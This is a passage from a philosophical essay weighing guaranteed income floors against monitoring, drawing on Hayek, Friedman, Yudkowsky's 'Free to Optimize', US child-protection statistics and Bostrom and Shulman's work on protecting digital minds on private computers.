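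Conditions restrict liberty as well as privacy. Claimants may have to think about their benefit before they save, spend two months abroad or move in with a partner. The DWP lists among its recent successes the case of a man who claimed to be single until investigators found a Facebook photo of him proposing. He had broken the rules and taken more than £70,000. But if the state paid every adult the same amount, it would have no reason to investigate his relationships.

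All these checks are meant to find people who have too much. The banks report claimants whose savings exceed the limit, but the law doesn't require them to report customers with nothing. They could easily search for those customers too, so a state that has built eligibility checks already has part of what it would need for a guaranteed income floor.

### A plain minimum and the power to refuse

Some of the best-known supporters of a minimum income wanted the state to do less in most other respects. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), called for "a sort of floor below which nobody need fall". He opposed setting everyone's income by some idea of what they deserved, because officials would have to direct people's lives to do it. The state can provide a minimum for those who cannot support themselves without such direction, as long as it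 does so outside the market and leaves wages and prices alone.

Hayek, however, supported checks. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he insisted that people should prove their need before receiving the minimum, so his version would have allowed a caseworker to visit James. He thought objections to means tests were irrational.

Milton Friedman came closer to a payment without checks. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he proposed a negative income tax, under which people with incomes below a certain level receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. In his example, the level is $600 a year and the rate is 50%, so someone with income Y below $600 receives

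0.5 × (600 − Y) = 300 − 0.5Y.

A person who earns nothing gets $300, and a person who earns $200 gets another $200, for a total of $400. The tax office needs to know what people earn, but not whom they live with, how they run their homes or why they are poor.

A grant of $300 to everyone, combined with a 50% tax on the first $600 of earnings, leaves each of these people with the same amount as the negative income tax. But the negative income tax requires the office to know a person's income before it pays her, whereas the state pays the grant first and collects the tax later. If the office loses her papers, she gets nothing under the negative income tax, but under the grant she still gets her $300 and the state loses some tax. People close to the floor have a strong reason to prefer the grant, because they can't wait while an office corrects its mistakes.

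The philosopher Karl Widerquist defends an unconditional income as necessary for freedom. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), he argues that a free person has the effective power to accept or refuse cooperation with others, which he calls the power to say no. Someone without property lacks this power. She could once have hunted, gathered or farmed for herself, but other people now own the land and everything else she would need, and the law keeps her away from it, so she must work for an owner on whatever terms she can get. Widerquist thinks owners who benefit from this arrangement owe her enough to live on, without conditions, so that she can turn their offers down.

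His argument explains what was wrong with the choice James faced. She had the right to refuse the caseworker, but using it meant losing money she needed to feed her son. With an unconditional income, she could have refused and still fed him.

Critics of unconditional income usually object that it lets idle people live off those who work. This objection is much weaker where machines do the work, as is Nozick's complaint about taxes on earnings.

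### The AI that adds $250

A superintelligence could help people far more precisely than a tax office could. Yudkowsky, who described the Sysop, later gave a reason to prefer less precise help in *Free to Optimize*. He imagines an AI whose goal is for a certain person to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts from its knowledge of her mind and surroundings that she will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives her $250 and she earns the rest. Another AI has a general policy of giving a flat $1,000,000. She still earns her $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750.

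The first AI supplied only 0.025% of the money, but if she had been going to earn less, it would have forecast that and given her more. The table shows how her total would depend on her own earnings, assuming perfect forecasts.

| She earns | Total with the AI that tops her up | Total with the AI that pays a flat sum |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
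| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Under the first AI, she ends up with the same amount whether she earns nothing or anything up to a million dollars. Under the second, every dollar she earns adds to what she has. One of the two voices in Yudkowsky's essay concludes that the second AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

The other voice objects that the first AI gives her $250 and leaves. If she then stopped working, she would have only the $250, so the outcome does depend on what she does. The reply is that a good enough forecaster would have foreseen that she would stop working and given her the whole million. This repeats a dispute about Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

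Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that also hands her $1,000,000, but only because it has calculated that she will then have exactly $1,999,750, the total it wanted. The payment is the same as under the flat policy, but she is again living out somebody else's plan. The sceptical voice complains that she now has to care about the exact reasoning behind a gift. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggests a simpler test: asking what the AI would have given her if she had worked more or less. People can partly apply this test to a public rule without inspecting an AI's reasoning. If everyone receives the same sum, each person can see that a neighbour who works twice as hard got no less.

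The example is about steering, but it also matters for privacy. The first AI needs detailed knowledge of the person to work out the $250. It has to make a forecast like this for everyone it helps, while an AI that pays everybody $1,000,000 doesn't need to make any.

A guaranteed floor works like the first AI, but at a much lower level. If the floor is $5,000, a woman who earns $30,000 benefits fully from every extra dollar, and only people who would otherwise have less than $5,000 gain nothing from their earnings. So the example is a weaker argument against a low floor than against an AI that has a target for everybody. The example applies just as well to many means-tested benefits, which shrink as people earn more.

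Yudkowsky also worries that people who count on help may stop using their own strength, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do. A flat payment doesn't solve this problem, and a very large one could make it worse. Someone with $1,000,000 would still gain from working, but she might not feel she needed to.

His tentative solution is to give people better rules instead of individual attention. He expects that people would pray to anything that resembled a god. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity always works the same way, so engineers learn how it works and build accordingly. A superintelligence could likewise give people a world whose basic rules are kinder than today's but just as stable, and simple enough to understand and plan around. He thinks modern law fails this test badly, since no single person can know all the regulations.

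Anyone can understand a flat grant that pays every adult $10,000 a year. By contrast, a claimant whose bank is searching her account for something the Department for Work and Pensions won't specify has to guess what will count against her. A flat grant also gives people no reason to plead with the guarantor or hide things from it.

### The price of paying everyone

Paying everyone costs more than paying only those in need. Suppose that 10% of people need help, that the grant is $10,000 a year, and that it would cost $200 per member of the population to check who qualifies. With checks, the average outlay per head is

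0.1 × $10,000 + $200 = $1,200.

Without checks, the floor costs $10,000 per head, which is $8,800 more than with them. If the mean income is $20,000, the extra cost is 44% of all income, and few societies would agree to it. If the mean income is $2,000,000, which a superintelligent economy might conceivably produce, the extra cost is 0.44%.

In general, giving the grant to everyone adds (1 − s)G − c per head to the total cost, where s is the share of people in need, G the grant and c the cost per head of checking. Checks are therefore hardest to justify where nearly everyone is in need. In the example, they would cost more than they saved if more than 98% of people were in need. Where few people are in need, a universal grant is affordable only if it is small compared with incomes.

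The $8,800 is gross spending. Taxes can recover part of it, and much of the tax money would return to the people who paid it. At a mean income of $20,000, a flat tax of 50% would fund the universal grant of $10,000. Someone on the mean income would pay $10,000 in tax and break even. Someone earning $30,000 would pay $15,000 and be $5,000 worse off, while someone with no income would gain the full $10,000.

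The universal grant still needs a much higher tax rate, 50% compared with 6% for the scheme with checks. A worker who earns another $100 keeps $50 instead of $94. Some people would work less, and the rate would then have to rise further. At a mean income of $2,000,000, the rates fall to 0.5% and 0.06%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

This result depends on the grant staying at $10,000 while incomes grow a hundredfold. Wealth then makes it cheap to end hunger for everyone without checks, but keeping everyone close to the average would still be expensive. If people came to think of the floor as half the mean income, the grant would rise to $1,000,000, and universality would again cost about 45% of all income.

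### What the provider would still have to know

Even a universal grant needs some records. The provider has to know that each recipient exists, is alive and collects only one grant, or people would claim money for invented or dead relatives. These identity checks reveal that a person exists and where to send the money, but not private details such as whether they drink or argue with their spouse.

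Taxes can bring back much of the monitoring that universal provision removes. To collect a 50% income tax, officials have to know what everyone earns, and people have a strong reason to hide it. The state could instead tax things that are hard to hide, such as land, power stations and data centres. If a few thousand companies owned most of what produced the wealth, the state could raise the money by inspecting those companies, without monitoring anyone else.

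The provider could also threaten to stop paying. If people live on the grant, the provider has power over them in Pettit's sense, even if it has never withheld a payment. A woman whose grant lets her refuse any employer can't refuse the provider in the same way. Courts and a constitution could protect the payments, but a superintelligent provider might be able to get around both.

The provider could reduce this power by giving people property instead of an income, like the shares of the solar system in the Sysop Scenario. Nobody could then threaten to stop their payments. But someone who gambles away their share or has it stolen has nothing left, whereas someone with an income only has to wait for the next payment.

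### What money does not reach

The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that resources matter because of what people can do with them, and that some people can do less than others with the same resources. Someone who can't walk needs more money than others to get around. Sen later listed other causes of these differences, including climate, disease, crime, local customs and the way families divide what they have. People need more income to live equally well where winters are harsh or the water is unsafe.

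Suppose most people need $8,000 a year to stay above the floor, but a woman with severe kidney disease needs $15,000. A universal grant of $10,000 leaves her $5,000 short. The provider could pay her a supplement, but it would have to check that she was ill, or many healthy people would claim it too. If 1% of people are in her position, the supplements come to only $50 per head. To avoid the check, the provider could raise everyone's grant to $15,000, which adds $5,000 per head. That is 25% of a mean income of $20,000 but only 0.25% of a mean income of $2,000,000, so a rich enough society could afford to give everyone the larger grant without checking who is ill.

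Some people's needs would cost more than even a rich society would pay to everyone. Free services could help many of them without eligibility checks, because healthy people don't want dialysis and few would take a wheelchair they didn't need. A clinic would learn about a patient's illness only because the patient came for treatment.

People can also lose what they receive, but the provider can limit the damage by paying often. A grant of $10,000 a year is about $833 a month or $27 a day. A man who loses a monthly payment the day after it arrives may have nothing for four weeks. If he is paid daily, he can lose only one day's money, and a thief has little to steal. He could still ruin himself by selling the next twenty years of payments to a lender for cash. Courts could prevent this by refusing to enforce such sales. That would restrict what he can do with his money, but it would not require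 anyone to watch him.

Frequent payments don't help when somebody takes the money every day. A violent brother can stand next to the man each morning and take his $27 as soon as he collects it, and the same problem affects children and other dependants whose share somebody else controls. The grant might even give captors a new motive, since a man who collected the payments of ten prisoners would make about $100,000 a year. To stop this, the provider could pay only people who collected their money in person and alone, but then it would be checking whether they were free to come, as it would under an exit guarantee.

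Other harms have little to do with money. A husband who beats his wife because he enjoys power over her will not stop when they both receive a grant. She may use hers to leave, if she can, but she has already suffered what the floor was supposed to prevent. A man whose daughter has died may be in despair whether he has $10,000 or $1,000,000. Money could pay for therapy or time off work, and it would relieve despair that came from debt, but it can't give him a reason to go on living.

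### How much less a provision promises

The gap between a provision and a guarantee depends on how many people a grant would leave below the floor. Nobody knows that number, but the worked example shows why it matters. In that example, 800,000 people were below the floor and the detector would miss 800 of them. We can compare a grant alone with a guarantor that rescues everyone it detects, which is a generous assumption.

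| Share of the 800,000 whom the grant lifts above the floor | People it leaves below | Extra people a guarantee would save | People watched for each extra person saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 399,200 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 80,000 | 79,200 | 101,000 |
| 99% | 8,000 | 7,200 | 1.1 million |

If the floor covers only income, a large enough grant might come close to the last row. The case for watching everyone would then be weak, because more than a million people would lose some privacy and liberty for each person the guarantee saved. If the floor covers torture, captivity and despair, the result would probably be much nearer the first row, or worse.

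A society could also pay everyone and keep the guarantee for anyone the grant didn't help. This would greatly reduce the number of rescues but not the amount of monitoring. If the grant left 80,000 people below the floor, only about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 9% without the grant.

A provision therefore avoids the enforcement objection, except as it applies to the power to tax and to withhold payments, because it doesn't include the promise that requires detection and intervention. It offers almost as much as a guarantee to someone whose only problem is a lack of money. It offers less to the woman with kidney disease, who may need more than the grant. The provider promises a woman locked in a cellar $27 a day, and has kept that promise when the money arrives, even if her captor spends it.

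## People who cannot ask for help, leave or collect

An opt-in guarantee works only if the person enrols, a guaranteed exit only if she asks to leave, and an unconditional grant only if she collects the money and spends it on what she needs. A two-year-old can do none of these things, and neither can a woman locked in a cellar, a man with advanced dementia, or a digital mind (conscious software, if such a thing is possible) on somebody's private computer.

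People who cannot ask for help, leave or collect need someone else to act for them, and that person may be the one mistreating them. A father can refuse monitoring on his daughter's behalf, keep her at home and spend her grant on drink, all without the guarantor breaking any promise. To do better, the guarantor has to find out how she is without waiting for her to tell it, so steps 3 and 4 of the enforcement objection apply again.

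The objection is weaker when applied to the girl herself. She has little privacy from her parents and already lives under their power, so an outside check may leave her freer. Her parents, brothers and sisters lose more privacy than she does, because nobody can watch her at home without watching them too.

### Archipelago's rules for children

In Scott Alexander's Archipelago, the world government, UniGov, has special rules for children because Alexander didn't think a free flight from the embassy was enough for them. He points out that an abused child may be too young to know she can leave, may believe she is evil, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. It also requires every child, whatever her other schooling, to take a class from a UniGov representative, where she learns about the other communities, gets a basic picture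 of the world free of her elders' indoctrination, and finds out where to hand in a request to leave.

The class intrudes on a community's privacy more than the embassy did. UniGov has to know that each child exists, or parents could keep a daughter out of class by never registering her birth. It has to send its own teacher into communities that otherwise decide for themselves how much they hear from outside. The teacher will also learn about the parents, since children talk about quarrels, debts and who drinks. A religious community may object even more to what the class teaches, because someone at UniGov decides what counts as indoctrination.

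Some evidence suggests that lessons can help children speak up. In American states that require schools to teach pupils about sexual abuse, school staff report about 22% more of it (plausible range 1% to 48%), and their reports are no less likely to be confirmed.

But a baby is too young for lessons. According to CWLA (2026), an American coalition of child-welfare organisations, officials identified 532,228 children as victims of maltreatment in 2024. About one in seven (73,087) were under a year old, more than in any other age group. Parents were 76.3% of the perpetrators. UniGov's only protection for babies is its child-rearing laws, and Alexander does not specify what those laws require or how UniGov would learn that a parent had broken one.

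### What American child protection finds

The United States already has a system for finding maltreated children. Relatives, neighbours, teachers and doctors phone a state hotline. Officials set aside the calls that allege no maltreatment or give too little information to act on, and caseworkers look into the rest. Kim and colleagues estimated that 37.4% of American children undergo an investigation by age 18, as *Childhood Prevalence of Involvement with the Child Protection System in Quebec* reports. Kim and Drake separately estimated that 32.4% of children in 28 states and the District of Columbia have at least one report by age 12.

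Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentator's analysis of the latest federal figures, reports 4.365 million referrals in 2024. Agencies took up 47.1% of them, with the following results for the children.

| Outcome | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Officials confirmed maltreatment | 15.8% |
| Officials did not confirm it | 56.2% |
| The agency offered help without deciding whether maltreatment had occurred | 13.9% |
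| Nobody had alleged anything about this child, who might be a victim's sibling | 11.8% |
| Other | 2.2% |

Officials confirmed the allegation for about 22% of the children whose cases they ruled on. Healio (2014) reports an estimate that 13% of girls and 12.1% of boys have a confirmed case by age 18, which would be about a third of the children who undergo an investigation before that age.

The other two thirds were not all false alarms. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which an unconfirmed report predicted a child's later reports and development almost as well as a confirmed one. Maltreatment can be hard to confirm because babies can't say what happened, and older children and adults don't always tell the truth. Standards of proof also vary by state. In 2024 Maine confirmed 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, a gap probably too large to reflect only differences in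 how parents treat children. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) find that reports have increased over time while confirmed cases have declined. The decline could mean less abuse, or that states such as New York and Texas, which recently made maltreatment harder to establish, now overlook more of it.

Kim and colleagues estimated that the share of children who undergo an investigation ranges from 10.2% for Asian and Pacific Islander children to 53.0% for Black children. Critics of the system blame biased callers, and say that many calls describe poverty instead of maltreatment. But the gap doesn't seem to narrow once caseworkers have looked into the calls, though one would expect it to if biased callers were the whole explanation. Black children are about 1.4 times as likely as children in general to undergo an investigation, and Black girls are about 1.7 times as likely as girls in general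 to have a confirmed case. The figures can't settle whether Black children suffer more maltreatment or investigators are biased as well as callers.

A grant to every household might reduce the number of investigations. Neglect accounts for 65.4% of the victims in CWLA's breakdown, and if some of that neglect is really poverty, the money would relieve it without a caseworker's visit. It would not help a child whose parent has enough food and withholds it.

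A superintelligent guarantor might also intrude on fewer families than caseworkers do now. American agencies look into about 4% of children every year, whereas the detector in the worked example flagged about 0.1% of people in each round of checks. Many parents might prefer a machine that was nearly always right to the risk of being reported by a neighbour. But the machine would have to monitor every home with young children, while a neighbour can report only what he happens to see and hear.

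### Whether a duty to report finds more abuse

Many countries have tried to find more maltreated children through mandatory reporting laws, which require certain professionals, or in some places every adult, to tell the authorities when they suspect abuse.

Ontario passed Canada's first mandatory reporting law for child abuse in 1965, and the other provinces followed over the next sixteen years. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* (Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) used a 2012 survey of Canadian adults to see what changed. Among people who said they had suffered abuse or witnessed violence between adults at home, 4.1% of those born by 1965 had been in contact with a child-protection agency before they were 16, compared with 15.3% of those born after their province's law. Among people who had suffered both physical and sexual abuse and had also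 been exposed to violence at home, the share rose from 16.6% to 47.8%.

Some of the increase probably reflects changing attitudes and larger agencies, and a comparison of generations can't separate these from the effect of a law. Contact also rose among people who reported no maltreatment, from 1.1% to 2.9%, though the survey didn't ask about neglect. Even in the youngest group, most people who remembered abuse had never met a child-protection worker. Tonmyr and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the laws have improved children's lives.

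How well mandatory reporting laws work seems to depend on the type of abuse and who has to report it. Mathews (2014), in *Mandatory Reporting Laws and Identification of Child Abuse and Neglect*, compared places with and without such laws and concluded that the laws appear to be associated with better identification of sexual abuse. Extending the duty from professionals to everyone looks much less useful. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, an American study, found no more confirmed cases of physical abuse in states with a universal duty. Members of the public made more reports there, but each report was less likely to be confirmed. Child Trends likewise concludes that a universal duty does not help people detect neglect accurately. A teacher who sees a child every day knows what is normal for her, which a stranger cannot judge from one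 tantrum in a supermarket.

A duty to report can also deter the people it is meant to protect from seeking help. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* describes an Indian law that requires all adults to report child sexual abuse, and says that adolescents there avoid asking for sexual health care for fear of being reported. A critic quoted by ProPublica thinks the American system endangers children because it "makes parents afraid to seek help". Children are reluctant to talk in any case, and a review cited in *Lessons learned from child sexual abuse research* found that only about half of the victims had ever told anyone. A guarantor that relied on children to confide in a teacher or a friendly machine would miss many victims.

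### Adults who cannot speak for themselves

A man with advanced dementia depends on whoever looks after him. His wife may enrol him, move him and spend his grant, usually with great devotion. If she is cruel, he can't report it, and a private conversation with the guarantor will reveal little because he may not remember what she did the day before.

A nurse who examines him every month will still notice bedsores, bruises and lost weight, without a camera in his bedroom. Dividing the power over him would also help. If his daughter controls the money and his wife runs the household, each has some chance of noticing what the other does. These checks are less reliable for distress that leaves no mark, such as fear of being shouted at. An exit option doesn't help him much, because he can't compare one home with another. Somebody else has to decide where he would be better off, and the guarantor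 can only replace or supervise that person's judgement.

### Minds on a private computer

A digital mind might have no body to examine. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that software of the right design could be conscious. If so, a computer's owner could create, imprison and torment people in a spare room. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, have denied that running a program is enough for consciousness, in which case there would be nobody on the computer to protect.

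Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper is mostly about how humans and digital minds could share resources. It suggests that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. This creates a problem for an unconditional grant. Suppose 8 billion people each receive $10,000 a year and digital minds have an equal claim. If one digital mind copied itself and the copies doubled every week, there would be about 8.6 billion of them after 33 weeks. The same budget would then pay everyone about $4,800, and a week later about $3,200. Shulman and Bostrom propose limits on reproduction, such as quotas or a bond from the creator large enough to cover the new mind's needs. Either rule works only if somebody finds out when a person has made a new mind.

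Bostrom and Shulman (2023), whose aim is to protect the vulnerable, state step 3 directly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They also think digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. They offer all this tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

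A victim who exists only as a program is harder to find than a prisoner in a locked cellar, who needs food and air, makes noise and is missed by other people. A computer used to torment someone may look exactly like one that forecasts the weather, and its electricity bill shows roughly how much it is computing but not what. To find the victim, the guarantor has to read the machine's memory and work out what the numbers there represent. It might still get the answer wrong, because there is no accepted test for consciousness and a program may beg for mercy without feeling anything or be in agony without printing anything.

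One computer could also run many minds at high speed. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times as fast as human minds, given enough hardware. If one computer held 1,000 captives, each running at 1,000 times human speed, together they would experience a million years of captivity every calendar year. In the earlier example of yearly contact with everyone, 50,000 people were in captivity at any moment, or 50,000 years of captivity per year. A single computer that the guarantor overlooked would contain twenty times as much. A promise to find 99% of victims is far less reassuring if the remaining 1% could include the captives on such a computer.

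The private hour fails here too. A mind at that speed would wait an average of 500 of its own years for a yearly visit. To match the average two-week wait of a human contacted monthly, the guarantor would have to call every 44 minutes. Even then, the captive might sincerely say that it was content to stay, because its owner had designed it to want that. Bostrom and Shulman warn that creators could engineer consent in this way, and say people should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its own creation. An owner could also let a captive software mind leave for a better computer but keep a copy captive.

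Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private computers without exposing their owners. A digital mind with full access to the machine would report only whether it had found a crime, then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it worked. This resembles the one-bit alarm, with the advantage that the inspector forgets what it saw. But it would still understand the owner's letters and diaries while it searched them. Public code would also let a torturer test the inspector until he found something it missed.

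If someone could run a mind entirely on encrypted data, which would be very slow, an inspector with access to every chip would see only noise. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. The guarantor could forbid large calculations that their owners refuse to decrypt, but that would take away a protection that hospitals, banks and dissidents also want.

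The guarantor's own thoughts might need inspection as well. Bostrom has used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings that an AI creates inside its own mind. A guarantor trying to predict whether a woman would fall into despair might model her in such detail that the model itself felt despair. Bostrom and Shulman think regulations may have to cover harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought. Someone would then have to inspect the guarantor, even though nobody else may be able to understand it.

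### Signed programs and proofs

Inspecting computers might be unnecessary if they could run only harmless programs. Many phones and game consoles already refuse to start software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, and some chips can send a signed statement identifying the program they have loaded. A society could require both features in every powerful chip and have a reviewer approve programs before anyone ran them. The guarantor would then need to know which program a computer was running but not what its owner wrote with it.

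Making chips run only approved programs would replace a loss of privacy with a loss of liberty. Programmers could no longer run a program as soon as they wrote it, and whoever approved programs could also reject a political one. The scheme would not cover older machines or secretly made chips. The assumption that a chip could withstand years of tampering by an owner with a good laboratory is also speculative.

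A zero-knowledge proof might make approval less intrusive, because it lets the owner convince an inspector that a calculation meets some condition without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs exist, although producing one usually takes far more computing than the calculation itself. They suit conditions that mathematicians can state exactly, such as "this is the approved accounting program", but nobody can yet define suffering in terms of computation, so they cannot yet show that a program contains nobody who suffers.

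Even with a definition, no inspector could test every program. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for all possible programs, whether their behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A law could avoid this problem by requiring owners to prove that their programs are harmless before running them, but this would burden people whose programs are harmless but who have no proof.

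A size limit would spare most people from inspection. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a significant degree of consciousness requires a good deal of computation and complexity. If so, the guarantor could ignore watches and cheap phones and inspect only large machines, most of which belong to companies. The limit would have to apply to memory as well as speed, since a slow computer could run the same mind slowly, and it would have to cover small machines linked together. But nobody knows where the limit should be, and any limit might come to include home computers as they improved. If people lived as software, as most do in Egan's polises, inspecting the computer would mean inspecting their homes and possibly their thoughts.

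### Watching only those who hold power over someone

The guarantor could leave most people alone and watch only those who have a dependant in their power. The hermit would keep his privacy because he has nobody in his power. So would a childless couple who shout at each other, as long as neither was in the other's power.

The American philosopher Hugh LaFollette defended a strong version of this idea in *Licensing Parents* (1980). He argued that societies require licences for activities such as driving and medicine because these activities can harm other people and demand competence, and because that competence can be tested reasonably reliably. Raising children can also do great harm and demands competence, so he concluded that the state should license parents if a reasonable test exists. He pointed out that the state already screens people who want to adopt. His test was meant to exclude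 only very bad parents, and he suggested that the state might place the children of unlicensed parents for adoption.

Much of the criticism concerns the test's accuracy. Suppose that 2% of applicants would seriously harm a child, and that a test identifies 80% of them but also fails 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, it would stop 16 dangerous people, let through four and refuse 98 who would have done no serious harm. About six in seven refusals would wrongly deny someone a family. LaFollette replied that people tolerate mistakes in other licensing systems. But someone who is refused a driving licence can still take the bus, and there is no comparable substitute for raising a child.

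In 2012, Jurgen De Wispelaere and Daniel Weinstock granted that children's welfare gives some reason to license parents, but argued that LaFollette could avoid the problems with his proposal only by weakening the licence until it had no real purpose. A guarantor might accept that result, because it has little need to predict who will be a bad parent if it can see how each child is doing. It could let anyone have children and check on those children regularly. A monthly examination would detect a baby's weight loss and broken ribs and leave the family unobserved the rest of the time, but it could not prevent a father from shaking his baby between examinations.

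Even this narrower watch would reach most adults if it covered every home with a child. If a third of homes contain a child at any one time, the guarantor can ignore the other two thirds, but most adults will have children at some point and be watched for eighteen years or more. The main advantage over watching everyone is that the guarantor can tell a parent who objects that the inspection protects someone who had no choice about living with him.

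Existing checks on people with power over children offer little guidance. Australia requires "Working With Children Checks" for many jobs and voluntary roles, but the evidence map *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* cites a review that found few tests of whether such schemes work.

### Dependants nobody has declared

Narrower monitoring starts with a list of people who hold power over others, but the worst of them will not be on it because captors do not apply for licences.

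The Austrian Josef Fritzl imprisoned his daughter Elisabeth in a cellar beneath his house from 1984 to 2008 and told the authorities that she had run away to join a sect. She bore seven children there, one of whom died soon after birth. Fritzl brought three of them upstairs, claimed that she had left them on the doorstep, and raised them with his wife. Officials approved the arrangement, and social workers visited the house to check on those children, unaware that three others were living in the cellar and had never seen daylight.

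To find people like these, the guarantor has to look for undisclosed power over others, which could be in any building. The search can be much less intrusive than a check on everyone's welfare. For human beings, the exit guarantee's list and yearly private meeting might be enough. Elisabeth would have missed her first meeting within a year, and her father's story about a sect would not have ended the search. Her children in the cellar were not on the list, but anyone searching for her would have found them too.

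The guarantor would need a list of computers, rather than people, to find digital minds. If only a few factories could make chips powerful enough to run a mind, it could start there and track each chip to its owner, much as inspectors account for uranium. It would then have to inspect the computers themselves, because an owner could lie about having a mind on his machine, as Josef Fritzl lied about where his daughter was. If the guarantor lost track of a chip, it could not count on noticing that someone was missing, because a mind created on a hidden computer would have no registered mother and no missed appointments to reveal that it existed.
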